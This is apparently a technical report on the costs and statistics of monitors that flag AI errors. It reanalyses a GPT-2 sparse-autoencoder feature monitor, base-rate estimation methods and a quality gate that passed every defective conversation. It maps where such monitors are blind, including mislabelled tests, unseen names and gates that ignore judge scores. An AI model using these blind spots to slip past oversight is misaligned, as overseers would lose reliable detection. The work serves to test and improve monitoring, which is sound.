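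| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of a missed error | $50 |
| Cost of a false alarm | $0.42, about 30 seconds of the agent's time |
| Base rate | 2% of queries |
| Traffic | 70% prompts like those in training, 15% with new places and objects, 15% with a reworded sentence |
| Hand-written rule | Fails on 5% of queries |

The 5% is there because real messages are messier than the test sentences, and a rule like this would sometimes misread them.

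The cheapest configuration was the feature monitor alone, with a threshold of 15. Munigety reports a TPR of 0.99, an FPR of 0.00 and an expected cost of $8.96 per 1,000 queries, which is 99.1% less than the $1,000 cost with no monitor. This configuration stayed cheapest at base rates from 0.5% to 10%, but at 20% the OR rule was cheapest.

### Checking the $8.96

The calculations in this subsection and the next two are this report's, not Munigety's. They use the paper's published figures and its formula for expected cost without running costs.

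At a base rate of 2%, 1,000 queries contain 20 errors, which would cost $1,000 if the monitor missed them all. Each percentage point of errors missed therefore costs $10. A monitor with a TPR of exactly 0.99 and no false alarms would cost $10, slightly more than the reported $8.96, so the published rates must be rounded.

The unrounded rates can be recovered from another of Munigety's results. The feature monitor pays for itself as long as a missed error costs at least $0.05. If it raised no false alarms, it would pay for itself whenever a missed error cost anything above zero, so a break-even of $0.05 implies an FPR of about 0.24%. For the total cost to be $8.96, the monitor must then miss about 0.8% of errors. Misses account for about $8 of that total and false alarms for about $1.

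Comparing the feature monitor's cost with $1,000 overstates its savings, because at these costs an operator with no monitor should have the agent review every draft. Needless reviews would then cost $411.60 per 1,000 queries, less than half as much as letting every error through. Reviewing every draft is cheaper than reviewing none whenever the base rate is above 0.83%. Compared with reviewing every draft, the feature monitor still saves 97.8%.

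The model also omits the cost of reviewing true alarms. At $0.42 each, the roughly 20 true alarms add about $8.30 per 1,000 queries, which nearly doubles the total to about $17.30. This hardly affects the choice of monitor, since it lowers the cost ratio only from 119 to 118. The model also omits the cost of running the monitor, which would add another $1 per 1,000 queries at a tenth of a cent per query.

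The threshold is less certain than the total. In an earlier test, at a threshold the paper doesn't state, the feature monitor had a TPR of 1.00 and an FPR of 1%, 3% or 4%, depending on the kind of prompt. Weighted by the traffic mix, the FPR is 1.75%, and the false alarms would cost $7.20 per 1,000 queries. That is less than the supposed optimum of $8.96, but the TPR is rounded, so the monitor could have missed enough errors to make up the difference.

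Rounding can't explain the difference at a base rate of 10%. Even with the least favourable rounding, the rates from the earlier test imply a cost of about $34 per 1,000 queries, compared with $41 for the feature monitor at a threshold of 15. If those rates also held in the cost test, the operator should have moved to the lower-cost threshold before errors became that common. They may not have held, because they are averages over five features and the cost test may have used different prompts.

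### High cost ratios and high base rates

Munigety writes in the abstract that OR is preferable when the error rate is high and AND is preferable when the ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost is high. These claims can't both be true. The error rate and the cost ratio affect the ranking only through k, the product of the error odds and the cost ratio, so raising either one must favor the same rule.

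At a base rate of 20% and a cost ratio of 119, k is about 29.8. At a base rate of 2%, k reaches the same value when the cost ratio is about 1,460, which means a missed error costs about $612. If OR is the cheapest configuration in the first case, it is also the cheapest in the second. Raising the cost ratio further can't make AND the cheapest again, because AND never catches more errors than the rule alone and OR never catches fewer. This is true at any threshold for the feature monitor.

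The claim about base rates is right in direction, but the claim about cost ratios is backwards. With the feature monitor's threshold at 15 and independent failures, AND would be better than the feature monitor alone at a 2% base rate only if the cost ratio were below about 2, meaning that a missed error cost less than about a dollar. This is because AND gives up about 5% of the errors to avoid false alarms that were already very rare.

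Munigety's third claim, later in the paper, is that AND is best at intermediate ratios "when the heuristic component is reliable". At the paper's costs and base rate, AND beats the feature monitor only if the rule misses fewer than about one error in 1,000. But a rule with so few misses and similarly few false alarms would be better used alone, because requiring the feature monitor to agree would add misses and prevent almost no false alarms.

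An earlier comparison in the paper may have encouraged the preference for AND. In that comparison, the rule had no artificial failures, and both it and AND scored perfectly on all three kinds of prompt. AND therefore did better than the feature monitor but only equalled the rule, although Munigety describes it as "strictly better than either monitor in isolation". The test can't show whether combining two detectors helps when one of them never makes a mistake.

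### Where OR should take over

The paper doesn't give the OR rule's TPR and FPR in the cost test, but we can estimate them by assuming that the rule fails on 5% of errors and 5% of correct drafts, independently of the feature monitor. The next table shows the expected cost per 1,000 queries under that assumption.

| Base rate | No monitor | Feature monitor | Rule | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
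| 0.5% | $250 | $3 | $33 | $14 | $22 |
| 2% | $1,000 | $9 | $71 | $58 | $22 |
| 5% | $2,500 | $21 | $145 | $144 | $22 |
| 10% | $5,000 | $41 | $269 | $288 | $22 |
| 20% | $10,000 | $81 | $517 | $576 | $22 |

The OR rule's cost barely changes with the base rate. The rule misses about one error in 2,500, so nearly all of its cost comes from false alarms on correct drafts, and the number of correct drafts falls slowly as the base rate rises. The feature monitor's cost rises almost in proportion to the base rate. The two cost the same at a base rate of about 5.2%, or 4.7% if the feature monitor raises no false alarms.

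Munigety finds the feature monitor still ahead at 10%, where the table puts its cost at nearly twice that of OR. To see what would explain the difference, let m be the share of errors that the feature monitor misses, c the share of those misses that the rule catches, and f the share of correct drafts that only the rule flags. Adding the rule is worthwhile when

$$k\,m\,c > f$$

With m at 0.8% and f at 5%, Munigety's result requires c, the share of the feature monitor's misses that the rule catches, to be above 47% at a base rate of 10% and above 21% at a base rate of 20%. An independent rule would catch 95% of those misses.

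The two monitors might fail on the same prompts. However, the artificial 5% failure was meant to represent problems with parsing sentences, and its description doesn't link it to the feature monitor's misses. The rule might also have raised more false alarms than its 5% failure rate suggests, in which case f would have to be between about 10% and 23%. Or the result might be due to the small sample. A miss rate of 0.8% is two misses in 250 prompts, so a single prompt could determine the point at which OR becomes the better choice.

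Letting OR use its own best threshold would only lower its loss, so that can't explain the discrepancy. The published TPR ceiling for AND, 0.94, doesn't help much either, because it is close to what independent failures would produce. The discrepancy remains unexplained without the rates for OR.

None of this changes the recommendation for an operator with a base rate near 2%. If the base rate could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, though, the two versions lead to different recommendations. The feature monitor is the better choice across the whole range on Munigety's results, but OR is better across more than half of it under the independent model. OR would also be the safer choice under that model, since it costs at most $13 more per 1,000 queries than the feature monitor and can save $19.

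### What counted as an error

All these calculations take the TPR and FPR as given. The more serious problem is what those rates describe.

To calibrate the monitors, Munigety tested each of ten features on 50 positive prompts, in which the feature's name was the right answer, and 200 negative prompts, in which the name didn't appear. For example, a sentence in which Mary receives something was a positive for the Mary feature, whether GPT-2 then answered "Mary" or "John". All ten features had an AUC of 1.00.

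GPT-2 gave hardly any wrong answers. It preferred the right name on 100% of the prompts in Munigety's test batch, and Wang and colleagues found that it did so on 99.3% of 100,000 examples. At the latter rate, an experimenter would need about 36,000 prompts to collect 250 genuine errors.

The cost test almost certainly used the same kind of label, which would make the TPR of 0.99 the share of sentences about a given name in which that name's feature was active. The paper refers to "real errors" when it discusses the results but doesn't say that Munigety collected any. It says only that the rates come from a test set with the 70/15/15 mix, and those are the same three kinds of prompt as before, which GPT-2 continued to answer correctly.

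If so, the $8.96 is the cost of a monitor that nobody has tested on errors. Suppose a customer's message makes Mary the right recipient and the model drafts a reply to John. The Mary feature might be active, because the model had identified the right recipient, or inactive, because it had mixed up the two people. The experiments don't include such a case. Munigety's other results suggest that the answer doesn't always depend on these features, since GPT-2 was still right on 98.4% of prompts with 15 of the name features removed at once. Munigety therefore warns that a monitor that reads one feature would miss cases in which the model produces a name without using that feature.

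The monitor would also flag correct drafts, because the Mary feature is active whenever Mary is the right answer, including when the model gets it right. An operator who installed one feature for each of the 16 names and acted on any alarm would send nearly every draft in this experiment for review, which is the $411.60 option at the paper's costs.

An easier way to look for such mix-ups in these sentences is to flag any draft whose name differs from the one the hand-written rule picks. This doesn't require the features. It wouldn't work on sentences that repeat both names, which Wang and colleagues used as adversarial prompts, because then no name appears only once. Such prompts would be a sensible place to look for real errors to test a monitor on.

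### A monitor tested on actual failures

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, used the same model and task but labelled each prompt by GPT-2's output. They had GPT-2 continue 300 prompts and counted a success only if the first word was the right name. It succeeded on 239 and failed on 61, an accuracy of 79.7%. They then searched 24,576 features from a public sparse autoencoder for those that were more active on the failures.

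With these labels, prediction was good but well short of perfect. The feature most strongly associated with failure had an AUC of 0.84. A classifier using the best 100 features reached 0.93, as did one using the model's raw activations.

That top feature was active on 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes, a TPR of 69% and an FPR of 1.3%. Under Munigety's formula, a monitor with those rates would cost about $317 per 1,000 queries (a figure in neither paper), 35 times the published $8.96. The two papers used different autoencoders and features, so these costs are for different monitors. If anything, $317 is too low, because Moghadasi and Ghaderi picked the feature as the best of thousands on the same 300 prompts.

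The feature responded to one word, "keys". An automated description of it mentions cryptographic keys, and it was active on the 45 prompts in which somebody hands over "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of those. The feature was essentially inactive on the other 255 prompts, so it would have caught none of the 19 failures there. Searching the prompt for "the keys" would have worked just as well. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated four more sets of prompts, the model kept failing on prompts that mention the keys, but a different feature ranked first each time.

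These labels don't quite fit the customer-service scenario either. Any first word other than the correct name counts as a failure, so a model that continues "gave the keys to" with "the" fails even though it hasn't mixed up the names. This may explain much of the gap between 79.7% here and the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues report, because they checked only whether the model preferred the correct name to the other one. Three papers on the same model and the same simple task therefore use two definitions of an error, and the apparent error rate is about 20% by one and less than 1% by the other.

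Other researchers have run into the same problem with labels. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) is about detecting cases where a model's written reasoning misrepresents how it reached its answer. It reports that the examples produced by instructing models to be unfaithful were the easiest to detect from activations in all seven models tested. Detectors trained on those examples failed to carry over to cases that annotators had labelled as unfaithful. The paper advises checking what labels mean against the raw data instead of relying on the documentation. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), an audit of monitors for AI agents, cites earlier work in which an AUC of 0.998 did not guarantee that a monitor had identified malicious content.

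A test can avoid this problem when what the monitor should catch is visible in the text. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a monitor, also built on sparse-autoencoder features, that looks for personal information in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. For privacy reasons, the developers trained it on synthetic messages, but they tested it on real ones, with labels marking the names, addresses, phone numbers and emails that Rakuten wanted to filter out. The TPR from such a test estimates how often the monitor catches what the operator wants it to catch.

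### Names the monitor hasn't seen

Even as a detector of names, the feature monitor was tested under easier conditions than it would face in a customer-service system. Munigety examined three changes to the prompts: new places and objects, a reworded sentence, and new names. The traffic mix includes only the first two, and the paper gives no AUC for new names.

The features changed most on new names. For eight names outside the original 16, the most active features were three that weren't among the ten selected, and they didn't distinguish between individual names. One, for example, responded most strongly to Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. Longer names such as Bartholomew were also difficult, because GPT-2 splits them into two or three pieces and the method reads the activations at a single position.

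A company's customers have far more than 16 names. If a tenth of the errors involved names that the monitor couldn't recognise, and it missed all of them, the cost at a 2% base rate would rise from about $9 to about $108 per 1,000 queries (also calculated from the paper's formula). OR would then be a much better choice, at about $27, because it doesn't depend on which names appear. The recommendation therefore depends more on the assumption about which names appear in the traffic than on whether the base rate is 1% or 4%.

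### What Munigety claims for the method

Munigety acknowledges that GPT-2 small is far smaller than current models, that the task uses a single sentence template, and that the sparse autoencoder is small and had little training. The costs are also assumptions, and an operator who used measured costs would get different totals and perhaps a different threshold. The list of limitations doesn't mention that the positives were not errors.

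Munigety claims that the method transfers to other deployments but the dollar figures don't. The method includes the cost model, the sweep over thresholds, the ranking of configurations and the sensitivity analysis. The claim is fair for the formula, because anyone can put in their own base rate and costs and the arithmetic will be right.

But the paper also lists the costs and the error rate as the inputs operators should replace, when the monitors' measured performance needs replacing more. An operator who changed only the costs and the error rate would keep a TPR of 0.99 that was measured on recognising names, and the resulting cost of catching errors would look more precise than it is. The operator would first need to collect drafts in which the model addressed the wrong person, along with correct drafts that mention two people, and measure each monitor and both combinations on them.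 At Munigety's assumed error rate of 2%, finding 100 such errors would mean checking about 5,000 drafts by hand.

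## Estimating how often errors occur

A switch point is useful only if the operator can tell whether the base rate is above or below it. This is hard to determine because people have to label every item in a sample, and the sample contains few errors when errors are rare. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.4 Thinking* estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs will not violate OpenAI's harassment policy. That is about one violation in 2,100 outputs, so a person would need to read more than 10,000 randomly chosen outputs to find five.

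Counting alarms takes much less work, but the share of items a detector flags can differ greatly from the share that are errors. In the earlier example of 10,000 references with a base rate of 2%, Opus flags 16.9% of them. The alarm rate overstates the base rate whenever the base rate is below FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 62% for Opus. Above that level, the alarm rate is too low because misses outnumber false alarms. Misses and false alarms can also offset each other. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a language model checking product recommendations made 8 mistakes in one direction and 16 in the other, so 24 mistakes moved the overall rate by only four percentage points.

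### Random audits

The most direct way to estimate the base rate is to have people label a random sample of real traffic. Suppose an audit of 500 items finds 5 errors. The best estimate of the base rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3% to 2.3%. For the citation checkers at a cost ratio of 50, that interval contains two switch points, 0.48% and 1.4%, so Gemini, Opus and Sonnet each have the lowest cost in part of it.

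Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many labels. Estimating a 1% base rate to within a quarter of a percentage point takes about 6,100. At İlter's rate of 0.14%, about half of all 500-item audits would find no errors. An audit that finds none still gives an upper limit on the rate of about 3 divided by the number of items, or 0.6% for 500 items. İlter's count of 13 fabrications among 9,012 references gives an interval of about 0.08% to 0.25%. This includes 0.21%, the rate at which the better choice switches between using no detector and using Gemini. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the references came from only 50 papers and fabrications may cluster within papers.

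An operator can estimate an error rate somewhat more precisely with the same number of labels by dividing the items into groups, sampling at random within each group and weighting the results by group size. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped a model's answers by its stated confidence. The models were often overconfident, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because the stated confidence only determines the groups. With 200 labels divided in proportion to group size, the typical error in estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy was 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a plain random sample. Taking the same number of labels from each group raised the typical error to 4.6 points, because many labels went to tiny groups.

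A model that isn't in use yet has no traffic to audit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* describes a substitute. The company took recent conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the final reply, and labelled the results automatically. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that this kind of simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for deliberately challenging prompts. But automatic labelling also produces false positives. If it wrongly flagged one in 2,100 harmless replies, the result would match the harassment rate above even if there were no violations.

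### Correcting the alarm rate

If the operator knows the detector's TPR and FPR, the alarm rate can be converted into a base rate. The alarm rate, a, is the number of alerts per item, as in the earlier discussion of review time:

$$a = p\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

Solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{a - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose a detector with a TPR of 0.9 flags 6% of items. If its FPR is 5%, the base rate is 0.01/0.85, or 1.2%. If its FPR is 4%, the base rate is 0.02/0.86, or 2.3%. If its FPR is 6%, the base rate is zero.

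The estimate is so sensitive because most of the alarms are false. The operator subtracts the FPR from an alarm rate that is only slightly higher, so a small mistake in either is large compared with the difference. The TPR matters much less. With an FPR of 5%, lowering the TPR from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the estimate only from 1.2% to 1.3%.

The FPR therefore has to be known very precisely. If the operator measured it on 500 correct items, a result of 5% could be off by about 1.9 percentage points either way, and the estimated base rate could be anything from zero to 3.4%. Measuring the FPR to within 0.25 percentage points would take about 29,000 correct items. Small samples can also produce impossible estimates, such as negative error rates. In the study of product recommendations, one of the checker's two error rates for a film dataset came from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected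 rates were below zero.

An operator who only wants to know whether the base rate is above a switch point can instead convert the switch point into an alarm rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this for limits on a model's failure rate, using the formula FPR + (TPR − FPR) × limit. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 5%, the switch points of 0.48% and 1.4% correspond to alarm rates of 5.4% and 6.2%. The range in which Opus is the cheapest checker therefore spans less than one percentage point of the alarm rate.

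Any interval for the corrected rate should include the uncertainty in the TPR and FPR. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this by simulation. The researchers used a language model to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar, and measured the model's error rates on 164 labelled pairs. They then resampled the papers, drew new values for the two error rates and recalculated the result 10,000 times. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites earlier work in epidemiology showing that a corrected rate can be further from the truth, on average, than the raw one.

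### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses labelled items only to learn the detector's error rates. If those items are a random sample of the traffic, this wastes information, because the number of errors among them is itself an estimate of the base rate. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from that number and adjusts it:

$$\hat p = \text{error rate in the audit} + \lambda\,(\text{alarm rate in other traffic} - \text{alarm rate in the audit})$$

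In the basic version, λ is 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the detector is useless, λ is near zero and the estimate comes almost entirely from the audit.

Suppose an audit of 500 items finds 6 errors, or 1.2%. The detector flags 7% of the audited items but only 6% of the rest of the traffic, so the audit may have picked up slightly too many errors by chance. Basic PPI subtracts this full one-point difference and gives 0.2%, which is far too large an adjustment for a detector whose alarms are mostly false. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 5%, the best λ is about 0.18, so the estimate becomes 1.0%.

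*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. The next table uses the paper's formulas to show how many human labels each method needs to match the precision of a random audit of 500 items. It assumes a base rate of 1.2%, a TPR of 0.9 and an unlimited supply of unlabelled traffic.

| Method | Labels needed if FPR is 5% | Labels needed if FPR is 0.5% |
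|---|---|---|
| Random audit | 500 | 500 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2,800 | 320 |
| Basic PPI | 2,000 | 260 |
| PPI++ | 420 | 190 |

With the weaker detector, Rogan-Gladen and basic PPI are much worse than ignoring the detector, and even PPI++ reduces the number of labels needed by only about 15%. A formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a detector is equally accurate on errors and correct items, that accuracy must be above 99% for Rogan-Gladen to beat a random audit at a 1% base rate.

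Results from real language models judging other models' outputs are not much more encouraging. Chen and colleagues estimated how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals were on average 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers and used a correction similar to Rogan-Gladen. This would have needed fewer human labels than a random audit for 6 of the 56 pairings on a text benchmark, and for none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy but would have needed four times as many labels as an audit. Wrong answers were common in these tests, and the rate of rare errors would be even harder to estimate.

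The variance formulas are also less reliable when an audit contains only a few errors. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) develops a related method that chooses which items to label as it goes. The paper reports "severe undercoverage" on a dataset of rare events, meaning that the method's intervals contained the true rate much less often than they should have.

A bad detector can't bias PPI as long as the audited items are a random sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds the condition that the detector wasn't trained on those items. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a method that also relies on random audits. Its intervals remained valid when all the judges were biased in the same direction, when their errors were strongly correlated, and when they all failed together on about 8% of items.

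The advantage reverses if the labelled items come from a benchmark. Suppose half the benchmark items are errors and the detector flags 47.5% of all the items. If it flags 6% of real traffic, basic PPI gives a base rate of 50% + 6% − 47.5%, or 8.5%, when the true rate is 1.2%. Rogan-Gladen gives the right answer, because the TPR and FPR don't depend on how common errors are in the benchmark. Lee and colleagues found the same in simulations. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.007 when the base rate shifted, while a method based on calibrated scores had an average bias of up to 0.14.

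Rogan-Gladen still requires an up-to-date TPR and FPR. An operator who saw Opus flag 16.9% of references in September and applied its TPR and FPR from May would estimate a base rate of 14% instead of 2%.

### A quality gate that reported no failures

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language-model judge scored each conversation, and a separate automatic gate decided whether it passed. In one batch, human reviewers read the transcripts and found nine recurring problems, two of which the gate had caught. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate passed every one, but the reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

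When a gate raises no alarms, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a base rate of zero or less, whatever the TPR. If the gate reliably catches a fifth of defective conversations, its lack of alarms still puts an upper limit on the true base rate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no limit is possible, which is right if the TPR is unknown. The alarm rate is always at least the base rate times the TPR, so the base rate can't be more than the alarm rate divided by the TPR. Seeing no alarms in 100 conversations puts an upper limit of 3.7% on the alarm rate. With a TPR of 20%, the base rate could then be at most about 19%.

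But the gate caught none of the 23 defects in that batch. If it had a 20% chance of catching each one independently, it would have missed them all less than 1% of the time. It missed them because the developers built it to fail a conversation only if the agent crashes, gives no reply or breaks a fixed rule, regardless of the judge's scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate passed every one. The gate's TPR for defects of this kind is close to zero, so its alarm rate is almost no help in estimating how common they are.

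For gates that do raise alarms, Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reported rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. They describe this as an illustration, and it is rough because their true positive rate of 18–22% is the share of recurring problems caught, not the share of defective conversations caught, and because they assumed the false positive rate instead of measuring it.

Human reviewers also miss errors. When two people independently checked 80 of the agent's conversations, one flagged 15 and the other flagged 9. Seven of their eight disagreements were over real defects that one of them had missed. A random audit by a single reviewer may therefore underestimate the base rate.

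### Weighted sampling for rare content

An operator can find more errors per label by sampling suspicious items more often and then correcting for having done so. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year. It estimates what share of views went to content that breaks a given policy:

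1. Existing safety models give each item a risk score.
2. The system draws a random sample in which an item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score. A small added constant ensures that no item has a zero chance.
3. A language model labels the sampled items using a written policy that experts have reviewed.
4. The system divides each item's views by its chance of selection, and calculates the share of this weighted total that belongs to violating items.

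If one item was ten times as likely to be drawn as another with the same number of views, it counts a tenth as much. The risk score therefore affects only which items get labelled. A poor score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. In a simulation with severely degraded scores, the intervals were 63% wider, but the average estimate was still within 0.3% of the true rate.

In three policy areas, using risk scores multiplied the share of violating items in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8, compared with sampling by views alone. But giving risk scores too much weight can make the estimate less precise. In the simulation, raising the risk score to the fourth power brought the violating share of the sample to a fifth but nearly tripled the width of the interval, because a few violating items with low scores were very unlikely to be selected and had a very large effect on the estimate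 when they were. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) reduces such swings by combining weighted sampling with separate groups, and reports lower errors than with either technique alone.

Weighting does not correct mistakes in the labels. As in the deepfake example, an FPR of 0.1% at a base rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags false. Dobi and colleagues calculate that, with a TPR of 90%, the measured rate would be 90% too high. Missed violations can lower the measured rate by at most the share missed, but false positives can raise it to many times the true rate. Pinterest therefore writes its labelling instructions mainly to keep the FPR low.

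Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate, and applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the estimated FPR exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. This rule is sensible but takes a lot of data to check. At a measured rate of 0.1%, the limit is an FPR of 0.01%, and showing that the FPR is lower would take about 30,000 harmless items with no false positives. Dobi and colleagues also advise drawing the validation items by the same weighted method, since the labeller may do worse on widely viewed or risky content. They keep the actual violation rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much label errors affect the published trends.

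### Why checking only flagged items isn't enough

Many operators already have people review flagged items, and these reviews can be used to estimate the base rate. If reviewers checked 500 flags from the detector that flags 6% of items, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 5%, they would find about 90 genuine errors. Caught errors would then make up 18% of the flagged 6%, or about 1.1% of all traffic. Dividing by the TPR gives a base rate of 1.2%, with an interval of only about 1.0% to 1.4%. This estimate doesn't depend on the FPR, because the reviewers have already removed the false alarms.

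The TPR is the weak point in this estimate. If the detector caught only 45% of errors, the same reviews would imply a base rate of 2.4%, and the flagged items would not show which figure was right. Choi and colleagues calculate what can be proved from a set of labels without assuming anything about the unlabelled items. On that basis, reviewing all 600 flagged items out of 10,000 would establish only that the base rate is between about 1.1% and 95%.

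A modest random sample of the unflagged items closes most of that gap. The other 9,400 items would contain about 12 missed errors, so a sample of 500 would probably contain one or none. If it contained none, the unflagged items would probably include at most 56 errors (0.6%). That would put the base rate between about 1.1% and 1.6%, compared with roughly 0.6% to 2.0% from a plain random audit with the same 1,100 labels. The TPR would remain less certain, anywhere from 66% to 100%.

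Samples chosen for difficulty mislead in a similar way. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) tested an automatic scorer that looks for unsupported claims in chatbot replies. For one type of prompt, 63% of the scorer's flags were right in a sample enriched with hard cases, compared with 97% in a balanced sample.

### Separate rates for different kinds of traffic

An average base rate can lead to the wrong choice of detector for every kind of traffic. Suppose 90% of references come from a source where 0.2% are bad, and 10% come from one where 10.2% are bad. The overall rate is then 1.2%, and with a cost ratio of 50, Opus is the cheapest citation checker at that rate. But using no detector is cheapest for the first source, and Sonnet is cheapest for the second. If the checkers' TPRs and FPRs are the same for both sources, choosing separately for each source costs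 about 29% less than using Opus on everything.

The detector's error rates can also differ between kinds of traffic, which makes a single correction unreliable. Crayton's scorer looked accurate overall, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38 replies) for one type of prompt to 33.3% (7 of 21) for another. However, a statistical test did not rule out equal rates across all prompt types, and another language model supplied the reference labels.

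Estimating a separate rate for every kind of traffic soon uses up the labels. Crayton applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to two types of prompt, with 48 labelled replies for each. The correction reduced the difference between their rates of unsupported claims from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Dobi and colleagues get several estimates from one sample by recording how each item's views divide between countries, parts of the site and other categories. This avoids drawing a new sample for each category, but the estimate for a category with few violating items still has a wide interval. It is therefore best to make separate estimates only for kinds of traffic whose base rates could plausibly fall on different sides of a switch point.

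## How to run the sensitivity analysis

Even a careful audit leaves a range of possible base rates, and that range may contain a switch point. The costs of mistakes and the detectors' own error rates are uncertain too. A sensitivity analysis varies these inputs to find out whether the best choice changes and how much a wrong choice would cost. An operator could run one as follows:

1. List every configuration, including flagging nothing and flagging everything, with the counts behind each TPR and FPR. For Opus, these are 549 of 606 bad references and 79 of 513 genuine ones.
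2. Set a low and a high value for the base rate and for each cost, and write down the reason for each.
3. Discard configurations below the convex hull, but keep any that are unusually cheap to run or so close to the hull that chance could explain the gap.
4. Calculate the switch points between the remaining configurations.
5. Map the cheapest choice over the base rate and the cost ratio.
6. Resample the counts to put an interval on each switch point.
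7. Calculate the regret of each remaining configuration, which is its extra cost over the best choice for the conditions that turn out to hold.

The second step assumes that all misses are equally harmful and that all false alarms are equally harmful. If they aren't, Provost and Fawcett suggest weighting each test item in proportion to the harm an error on it would do.

### Mapping the best choice

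The next table shows which of the six citation-checking options is cheapest at several base rates and cost ratios. It leaves out HALLMARK's cascade, whose figures are an upper bound.

| Cost ratio | Base rate 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No detector | No detector | No detector | Opus |
| 10 | No detector | No detector | Gemini | Opus |
| 20 | No detector | Gemini | Opus | Sonnet |
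| 50 | Opus | Opus | Sonnet | Sonnet |

An operator who believes the base rate is 1–5% and the cost ratio is 10–50 has four options to consider. The difference in cost between options is sometimes tiny. For example, at a base rate of 1% and a cost ratio of 10, using no detector costs the equivalent of 100 false alarms per 1,000 references, and using Gemini costs the equivalent of 102.

Sometimes the map shows that one classifier is best across the whole range of plausible conditions. In an example from Provost and Fawcett, correct items outnumber errors by five to one, a false alarm costs $10–$20 and a miss costs $200–$250. The odds-cost product k is then between 2 and 5, and the same classifier is best throughout that range, so only its threshold needs adjusting. If k is between a third and 2, three different classifiers are each best in part of the range.

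A grid of base rates shows only which two tested values each switch point lies between. In the row for a cost ratio of 10, the choice changes from Gemini to Opus somewhere between 2% and 5%, and the switch-point formula puts the change at 2.4%. Munigety's GPT-2 sweep similarly places the change to the OR rule only somewhere between 10% and 20%. A coarse grid can also skip a configuration. At a cost ratio of 50, an operator who tried only 0.1%, 1% and 10% would miss Gemini, which is the best choice from 0.21% to 0.48%. A finer grid would help, but the formula gives the exact answer with less work.

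### Putting an interval on a switch point

The formula is exact only for the measured TPRs and FPRs, which would have differed slightly with other test items. Drummond and Holte estimate the effect by resampling errors and correct items separately. For Opus, the operator simulates 606 bad references, each with a 90.6% chance of being caught, and 513 genuine ones, each with a 15.4% chance of being flagged. The operator then does the same for Gemini, recalculates the switch point, and repeats the whole process at least 500 times.

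At a cost ratio of 10, the 95% interval for the switch point between Gemini and Opus is roughly 1.5% to 3.2%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty in the false positive rates, which are estimated from about 26 false alarms by Gemini and 79 by Opus. Testing four times as many genuine references and the same number of bad ones would narrow the interval to about 1.9% to 2.8%.

This calculation treats the two models' verdicts as independent, but both models judged the same references. Resampling whole references, each with both verdicts, is better, and Drummond and Holte do this when they compare classifiers. If two detectors tend to make the same mistakes, an unusually hard set of test items raises both error rates but has little effect on the difference between them. In one of Drummond and Holte's examples, the separate 90% intervals for two classifiers overlap under all conditions, even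 though the difference between the classifiers is statistically significant under all of them.

Some switch points have no useful interval. With independent resampling, Sonnet would catch fewer errors than Opus in more than a quarter of rounds, so the operator should treat the two as tied and choose on other grounds, such as price.

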